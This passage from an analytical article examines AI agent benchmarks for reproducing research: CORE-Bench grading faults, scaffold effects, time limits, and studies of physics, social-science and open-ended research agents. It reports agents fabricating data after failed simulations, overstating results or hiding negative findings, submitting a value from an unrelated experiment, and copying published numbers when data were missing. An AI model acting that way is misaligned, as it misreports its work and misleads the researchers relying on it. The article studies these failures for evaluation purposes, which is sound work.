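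After a manual check, the developers judged Opus 4.5's answers correct on eight tasks and dropped a ninth, which needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. On some of the eight, the grader had penalized tiny numerical differences. On others, the question had more than one reasonable reading or the agent had used a valid but unexpected method. Anthropic cites an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991…, and also mentions tasks whose results vary at random and so can't be reproduced exactly.

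The published counts are slightly inconsistent. A score of 78% is 35 of 45 tasks, and 95% is 42 of 44, but adding the eight tasks to 35 gives 43. The counts agree if either the dropped task or one of the eight had originally passed. Either way, Opus 4.5 was responsible for only two of the ten failures that the grader recorded. The developers attribute these two to unresolved dependencies and to trouble identifying the relevant results.

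The scaffold's share of the improvement is harder to estimate. The 42% and 78% scores both come from the uncorrected grader, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for the Claude Code run. On the corrected tasks that Nadgir and colleagues published in June 2026, Opus 4.5's scores with the two scaffolds differed by 8 points, not 36. The tasks and the grader had both changed by then, and the settings may have changed too, so the 36-point gap is a poor estimate of how much Claude Code adds.

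### Why weaker agents hid the errors

When CORE-Bench came out, the best agent solved about a fifth of the Hard tasks, and many runs got stuck on package versions. A grader that rejects correct answers does not change the score of a run that never reaches a correct answer.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, and f the share of tasks on which the grader rejects correct answers. If these faults are unrelated to how hard a task is, the share of recorded failures that are the grader's fault is

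pf / (1 − p + pf)

With eight faulty tasks out of 45, f is about 0.18. Grading errors then cause about 4% of the recorded failures for an agent that really solves 20% of the tasks, and 77% for an agent that really solves 95%. Someone who read ten of the first agent's failed runs would probably find no grading error.

The same thing happened in software engineering. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a benchmark of changes to real software projects and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. In one task, the instructions led agents to report an application's name as `Sample.app`, while a hidden test expected `Sample`. No agent configuration had solved this task before the repair, and all five systems reported in the study solved it afterwards. Dan and colleagues had already compared every task's instructions with its tests, but they found 39 more suspect tasks only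 when they examined why strong agents had failed.

### What the audit of CORE-Bench found

Nadgir and colleagues used their analysis of agents' logs to look for such faults, and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks.

| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects valid answers | 7 | The output contains the same accuracy rounded and unrounded, and only one form passes |
| Nobody can solve the task | 4 | A required dataset is no longer online |
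| The question is unclear or mistaken | 3 | It asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one |
| The reference answer is wrong | 1 | It asks for the highest value on an axis, but the recorded answer is the lowest |

Some of the errors had survived careful checking. One question asked which line in a plot was highest at the tenth iteration, and three runs of the script during construction had given the same answer. When several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied. In another task, the answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6, as the original authors had, or Python 3.12.

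Agents could take shortcuts on another 20 tasks, four of which also had errors. One question was how many counter-arguments about methods had been offered in defense of a study. An agent could answer it by counting the rows marked `TRUE` in a data file, without running the paper's analysis. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had a fault. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16, edited 15 and added ten new ones to produce the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1.

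They also argue that weak agents did not get far enough to use shortcuts. This is less convincing than the same argument about grading errors, because an agent can count rows in a file without a working installation. Some of the passes from 2024 may therefore have come from shortcuts. Strong agents evidently did not need shortcuts much, since Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95% on the manually checked original and 90% on v1.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

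Nadgir and colleagues built a second set, CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), to test whether high scores carry over to other fields. It has ten tasks in engineering, five in physics, two in economics and two in computer science. Twelve agents, all using Codex CLI, scored between 84% and 100%, and the best five were statistically indistinguishable.

The way this set was built probably raised the scores a little. A first round of log analysis had left 24 tasks. They then ran the same 12 agents, examined only the tasks that agents had failed, and removed five more as faulty. The removals may all be justified, but a review of failures alone cannot find tasks that agents passed for the wrong reason. Repairing the benchmark also doesn't remove the bias in its original selection of papers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that Code Ocean, the source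 of CORE-Bench's papers, favors projects that are already reproducible.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Differences between agents are easier to interpret with most of the faulty tasks gone. Nadgir and colleagues ran three models, each in CORE-Agent, OpenCode and its developer's own scaffold (Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the Opus models). The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the long-run success rates compatible with a score on a limited number of tasks.

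| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (36–66) | 84.6% (70–93) | 94.9% (83–99) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (67–91) | 82.1% (67–91) | 89.7% (76–96) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (91–100) | 82.1% (67–91) | 92.3% (80–97) |

A scaffold's effect on the score seems to depend on the model. The fairest comparison is between CORE-Agent and OpenCode, because all three models ran in both. Moving from CORE-Agent to OpenCode raised GPT-5.4's score by 33 points, left Opus 4.5's unchanged and lowered Opus 4.6's by 18. The difference between GPT-5.4's change and Opus 4.6's is more than four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.4 did run with "high" reasoning in OpenCode instead of "medium", but in Codex CLI the same change made a difference of only one task.

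The comparison with the developers' own scaffolds shows the same pattern. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 17 tasks in Codex CLI that it failed in CORE-Agent, and it solved none in CORE-Agent that it failed in Codex CLI. Opus 4.6 solved only three more tasks in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. If each of those three were equally likely to favor either scaffold, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. The table therefore gives strong evidence that CORE-Agent suits GPT-5.4 badly, but almost none that it suits Opus 4.6 better than Claude Code does.

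Nadgir and colleagues also calculated the score an agent would get if someone could pick the best scaffold for each task. It was 100% for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5. This is like giving the model three attempts at each task and counting the best. At the success rates in the table, the chance of a perfect combined score would be nearly 90% even if failures fell on tasks at random. The result is therefore weak evidence for their view that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve, though it does suggest that none of the 39 tasks is impossible.

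In one task, an error in the scaffold and the model's response to it both contributed to a failure. The agent had to reproduce a classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it separates two groups. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder, so the input folder was empty. Instead of repairing the links, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 found the same broken links, recreated them correctly and passed.

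CORE-Agent also changed how models got their answers. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but in only 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Nadgir and colleagues attribute CORE-Agent's lower accuracy largely to cases where the agent read a figure after failing to run the code. However, Opus 4.6 read figures in 31% of its CORE-Agent runs and still solved every task.

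In December 2025, the effect of the scaffold already seemed to depend on the model. Replacing CORE-Agent with Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, Sonnet 4.5's by 18 and Sonnet 4's by 13, but lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. The developers suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hinder more capable models. Opus 4.6 later got a perfect score in CORE-Agent, which is evidence against the instructions hindering every strong model.

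An agent's score can differ between versions of the same scaffold. With GPT-5.1, accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0. In the newer version, the agent issued about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a score should describe the scaffold, and this result suggests that the description should include the version.

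The scaffold does not always matter this much. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired software tasks. Two models' scores varied by less than two points across scaffolds, and the third's varied by 7.5. But eight of the nine scores were above 89%, which left little room for a scaffold to improve them. The scaffold made more difference to token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

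*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Reliability was 0.85 on the original CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. It was high on CORE-Bench even though GPT-5.4 came last of the three models in CORE-Agent and first in OpenCode. A likely reason is that scores on the original tasks ranged from under 5% to 78%, and a scaffold can reorder a few strong models without putting a weak one on top.

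Scaffolds can also cause failures unrelated to the quality of the agent's work. In two of the scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tested, the agent's version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) differed from the grader's. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version, the grader then crashed, and the run was counted as a failure.

### Time and cost limits

In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 failed the AUC task that it had passed in CORE-Agent. It found the cause of a crash, fixed it and computed the right value, but its 45 minutes ran out before the answer could be collected. In CORE-Agent, it would have had more than four hours left. Counting this run as a pass would raise Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code from 92.3% to 94.9%, so the 45-minute limit explains part of its small deficit there.

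The 45-minute limit is also tight because Siegel and colleagues accepted papers whose code ran for up to 45 minutes. On the slowest papers, a single run could use all of an agent's time and leave none for installation. In practice, agents can often run only the part of the code they need. One task in CORE-Bench OOD takes around 50 minutes to run, and two agents still solved every task in the set.

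Spending limits have a similar effect. Siegel and colleagues originally allowed $4 per task, while the Inspect Evals version has no set limit, so an agent that spends heavily on installation could fail under the original limit but pass without one.

Whether a timeout is a real failure depends on the purpose of the test. A journal that wants to check hundreds of papers has good reason to prefer an agent that finishes in 45 minutes, but someone who wants to know whether a model can resolve a version conflict learns little from a run that timed out. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now gives agents eight hours for every task, and its developers report that the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Dan and colleagues kept a 50-minute limit but graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Of the 78 runs in which Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit, 65 passed. The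 same grading rule on CORE-Bench would help agents that save a provisional answer early.

### Whether to replace a saturated benchmark

A benchmark is *saturated* when its scores no longer separate the best agents. Nadgir and colleagues take their test for this from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and treats them as indistinguishable if

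s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

where n is the number of tasks. On v1.1 the gap is 2.6 points and the threshold is 12.4. Dividing by √n instead of n is very lenient, because it treats 39 tasks as if they were about six. With n in its place the threshold would be 5.0 points, so v1.1 would still count as saturated.

The usual response is to build a harder benchmark. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark "already dead" if it launches with the best model scoring 80%, and recommends a starting score of 0.1% to 10%. It also cites Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement.

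Harder tests let developers see improvements that would not show up on a test agents already pass. They also matter to people who worry about what AI systems might be able to do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses how evaluators use benchmarks to put an upper limit on a model's abilities, which they cannot do if the model passes every test.

Sometimes a benchmark is too faulty to keep using. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests probably accounted for much of the remaining 19.1%.

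Nadgir and colleagues object that developers who discard a benchmark at this point lose information it can still provide, such as what each agent costs to run. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 (at its high setting) both scored 97.4% on v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Repeated runs can also show which agents give the same result every time. Dan and colleagues add that most agents in use are smaller and cheaper than the best ones, and that a task every recent agent solves is useful for detecting faults, because if a new version of a product fails it, something has probably broken. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that replacing a benchmark requires collecting new tasks, getting people to adopt them and agreeing on standards.

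There is less reason to keep an old benchmark when the aim is to study why agents fail. GPT-5.4 at its high setting, run in Codex CLI, failed only one of the 39 tasks, which is too few failures to learn much from. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 46 came from CORE-Agent and OpenCode. Those 46 failures show more about how the two scaffolds handle difficulties than about what the best agents still cannot do.

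Faults in a new, very hard benchmark stay hidden until agents begin to succeed. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. But if every agent scores zero on the whole benchmark, this sign can't distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. Developers can include a reference solution to prove that a task is possible, but this does not prove that the grader accepts other correct answers. The problems in SWE-bench Verified came with working solutions, yet their tests still rejected valid alternatives.

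Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' order (the rank correlation was 0.958). The defects therefore mattered little for comparing agents, but they misled anyone who used the scores to judge what agents could do or read the failed runs to find out why agents failed.

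Terminal-Bench's developers now revise the benchmark continuously instead of replacing it. For version 4.0 they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. Users have to rerun their agents when the first digit of the version number changes, but only need to regrade old runs when the second digit changes. Scores from different versions are still hard to compare. An unchanged agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks would score 78% instead of 80% if the developers removed ten tasks that every agent solves.

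## Failures that remain once the code runs

Even with a working environment and a fair grader, an agent can report the wrong quantity, code a formula incorrectly or draw a conclusion that its results do not support. On the corrected CORE-Bench tasks, a wrong metric or calculation was the most common cause of failure, even though the agent had the paper's code. An agent has more opportunities to make such errors when it has to write the analysis itself, and more still when it has to design the study.

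### Physics papers rebuilt from scratch

*PRBench* contains 30 tasks from 11 areas of physics. The agent receives a published paper and a list of required outputs, and must write the simulation code from scratch. Setup takes little work because each container comes with Python and the usual numerical packages. Physicists at Peking University reproduced every paper first, and a grading agent compares each attempt with their code and data.

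The score combines four grades:

score = 0.05 × methodology + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

Each attempt receives four grades: methodology (identifying the right formulas and algorithms), code (implementing them correctly), data (matching the reference numbers) and completeness (handing in all the files). The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI, earned 78% for methodology, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness. Its weighted overall score was 34%; equal weights would have given 58.5%. A full reproduction requires more than 90% in all four, and no agent achieved this on any task.

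A single mistake can ruin a program that otherwise looks finished. In one condensed-matter task, an agent left out a factor of *i* (the square root of −1) in one term, and every value in the computed array came out as "not a number". In a task on shaping laser pulses, an agent omitted a command that puts the data in the right order before a Fourier transform. The pulse was 500 femtoseconds out of place, which left practically nothing in the part of the output that mattered. The same agent had overestimated two parameters by factors of 20 and 62, so adding the missing command alone would not have fixed the result.

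Such mistakes often produce a plausible number and no error message. An agent could catch many of them by running its code on a simple case with a known answer, but *PRBench* reports that agents rarely did so.

Other failures came from the agent's choice of method. One nuclear-physics paper used equations in which the particles and the field they move in determine each other. The agent solved a simpler version with a fixed field. Its total energies and nuclear radii were reasonably close, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, far outside the tolerance of 0.5 MeV. A grader that checked only the total energies might have passed this work.

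In several tasks, agents made up data after their simulations failed, although the instructions had forbidden it. One wrote most of a complicated simulation, then drew the required curves from decay constants typed into the plotting script. The files had the right format, but some of the numbers were wrong by orders of magnitude.

*PRBench* does not count how often each kind of failure occurred, so we cannot tell whether slips or poor choices lowered its scores more. Some failures were ordinary engineering problems. Agents built matrices too large for the container's 2–8 GB of memory, or wrote simulations too slow to finish in time.

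### Failures that leave no trace in the report

A physics benchmark can compare the agent's numbers with known ones, but original research has no known answers to check against. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how agents worked and what they concluded. They turned published papers from seven fields into 100 tasks. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what puzzle remained, but not the paper's method or findings. Thirty tasks have a measurable target and 70 are open-ended. The agent has to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyze them, write a report and review it.

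Eight agents each attempted every task once, producing 800 runs. Experts read a sample of complete runs and compiled a list of 45 failure patterns. An agent acting as judge then recorded which of these patterns appeared in each run's logs, code, data and report. The table lists some of the most common.

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent's own review finds a critical flaw, but the conclusion stays the same | 82.5% |
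| The report overstates the result or hides negative findings | 78.1% |
| The conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| The code does something other than what the report describes | 72.1% |
| The agent tests its claim in a way that cannot fail | 69.0% |
| The agent measures something other than what the task requires | 68.1% |
| The report makes a claim that no experiment in the run supports | 60.5% |

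Someone who reads only the report cannot detect several of these failures. For example, an agent without suitable data may generate artificial data that contain the effect it is looking for, apply its method, detect the effect and report a successful test. The report may describe the method and quote the numbers accurately, but a reader would have to inspect the script that generated the data to learn that the test could not have failed.

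Even someone who reads the code can miss the problem. One task required a search for the best way to protect a quantum computer from errors. The agent's program contained a real search but returned a stored answer by default. The search ran only if the user changed a setting, which the grader never did. The stored answer probably came from an earlier run of the search, so a reviewer would notice the problem only by working out which part of the code had run.

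Fei and colleagues compared their judge with experts on 50 runs. The judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, while a language model that read only the transcript in a single pass found 63.5%. Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra files, but the judge also had a detailed rubric and could run code, which may explain part of it.

The most common failure in the table can be detected because the agent writes the flaw down. In a task on forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems, an agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything and explained only 7.6% of the variation in the data. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable", yet it opened the abstract with it. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken little work.

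Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the 82.5% figure because it describes one of the patterns concerning depth of reasoning and willingness to change course, which are harder to judge.

Engineering problems such as crashes and numerical instability made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 recorded failures, partly because just seven of the 45 patterns concern engineering. Even per pattern, engineering failures were only about half as common as the others. But the judge recorded an average of 16 failures per run without identifying which one ruined the result, so these counts cannot show what share of runs failed because of engineering.

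Fei and colleagues also attribute the underlying weakness to the models, because the same patterns appeared in all eight agents. However, six of the eight agents used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold, so their design cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

### Social science with and without the authors' code

Two studies from 2026 tested agents on published social science. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues) gave agents the original code and data. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues) gave them the data and a description of the methods that a language model had extracted from the paper, leaving out the results.

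Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents 221 questions about the results of 54 papers. Except for ten questions that the available data cannot answer, they asked only about results that had come out the same in three manual runs. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1% correctly.

| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 93.4% | 62.1% |
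| Wrong answer | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| No answer, because the code did not run or did not produce the output | 0% | 17.8% |

Codex's missing answers came from problems such as an R package it could not install, a file path that existed only on the author's computer, or code written for Stata, a commercial statistics program the machine did not have. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to automated reproduction is fragile software, not the analysis itself. Their figures only partly support this, because even Codex gave more wrong answers than missing ones. But a bad installation can also cause a wrong answer, so the true share of software problems may be higher than 17.8%.

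The comparison is not quite fair to Codex either. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to run the original code and change it only if necessary. Codex did badly with those instructions (47.2%), so they told it to write a new script that preserved the original analysis. That raised its score, but rewriting may have introduced new errors.

On the ten unanswerable questions, the right response was to report that the data were missing. Both agents always did so when they had only the code and data. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these questions fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the number from the paper. The overall score didn't show this drop, since both agents' accuracy over all 221 questions rose slightly.

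In another test, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the paper and told them to try alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions was then 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Only Codex's result suggests that the instruction itself did harm, because Claude Code had done slightly worse with the paper alone, and even that result is based on just ten questions. Alizadeh and colleagues, however, present the instruction as harmful to both agents.

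Kohler and colleagues' agents had to write the whole analysis for 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients (the estimated effects in a statistical model) it produced, and more than 80% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Those are generous standards, since always guessing a positive sign would be right 68% of the time. Only 43% of the coefficients came within 2% of the published value. These figures exclude the coefficients that the agent left out, almost a fifth of the total.

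Another agent, also running GPT-5.4, traced the causes of differences in badly reproduced tables by comparing the paper, the extracted description and both sets of code. The most common cause was steps omitted or misdescribed in the paper, followed by mistakes by the agents. The other causes included missing data and faulty extraction.

One paper, for instance, did not specify which numeric code identified Democrats in its data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. The omission and the wrong guess both contributed to Claude Code's error, so counting it only against the paper is somewhat arbitrary.

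The labels also seem inconsistent. For one table, a political-science paper used a special method to separate a direct effect from one that works through another variable, and several agents substituted a simpler method. The tracing agent attributed the error to Claude Code in one case, but to the paper when GPT-5.3 Codex did much the same from the same description. The finding that papers cause more errors than agents is therefore tentative.

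Since the two studies used different papers and standards, the difference between their scores does not measure how much the authors' code helps. The psychology study is a better measure because it varied access to the code on the same papers, and it found a benefit of about 30 percentage points. All 140 runs in that study finished, so failure to submit results cannot explain the errors. The researchers are sorting the errors into mistakes in processing data, defining variables, choosing a model and computing the result. They have added a fifth type for agents that rewrote unavailable software and got a different answer. They are withholding the counts until two people have checked the labels.

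### Open-ended machine-learning research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers but no method to follow. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference. They scored it 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

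The engineering went well. The agents repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and they later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personas study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

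The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human authors later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to run a different experiment. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject every paper.

This resembles the most common failure in Fei and colleagues' study, where agents found a flaw but kept their conclusion. But the two studies differ on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Both studies tested Opus 4.8, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. It might come from the longer runs, the repeated outside reviews or a narrower definition of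 misconduct.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, showed nearly all the same weaknesses, which makes it less likely that the weaknesses are specific to one model or scaffold.

Agents can do much better when the goal is to improve a single number. Prime Intellect had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, from a baseline of 3,290 toward the human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

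### Has failure moved from setup to scientific judgment?

Many late failures in these studies have little to do with scientific judgment. Leaving out a factor of *i* is a coding mistake, and an agent that does not know how a dataset identifies Democrats lacks information that the paper should have supplied. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit well with the view that agents have largely solved setup and now fail at scientific judgment, but the other studies fit it less well.

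The choice of tasks also affects where failures appear. PRBench provides the main packages in advance, so agents have few chances to fail at installation. On ResearchEnvBench, which tests only setup, agents failed to get the GPU check working on more than half of the eligible repositories.

Better setup would in any case make late failures a larger share of the total, even if agents' judgment stayed the same. Let s be the share of runs that get through setup, and r the share of those that then produce the right result. The share of all failures that happen after setup is

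s(1 − r) / (1 − sr)

Suppose the code executes in a fraction s of runs, and a fraction r of those runs succeed. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.95 while r stays at 0.8, late failures grow from 17% to 79% of all failures. They also rise from 10% to 19% of all runs, because more runs get far enough to fail late, even though the agent is just as good at the later work as before.

Alizadeh and colleagues' results show a similar pattern on a fixed set of questions. Wrong answers made up about half of Codex's failures and all of Claude Code's. But the two agents date from about the same time and worked under different instructions, so the pattern reflects a difference between a weaker and a stronger agent, not a trend over time.

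CORE-Bench comes closest to testing the same tasks over time. The best score on its hardest level was 21% in 2024, and in 2026 an agent solved every task in the corrected version. The best agent no longer makes setup errors or wrong calculations there, so both must have fallen a great deal, and the best agents' failures have not just moved from setup to a later stage.

A direct test would run older and newer models on the same papers, in the same scaffold, and have people label the causes of failures without knowing which model produced them. The papers would have to be hard enough that the newest models still fail. The 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' study might be suitable, because people have already reproduced them and the original code is available for comparison. The agents would need to start on a bare machine, or there would be few setup failures to count.
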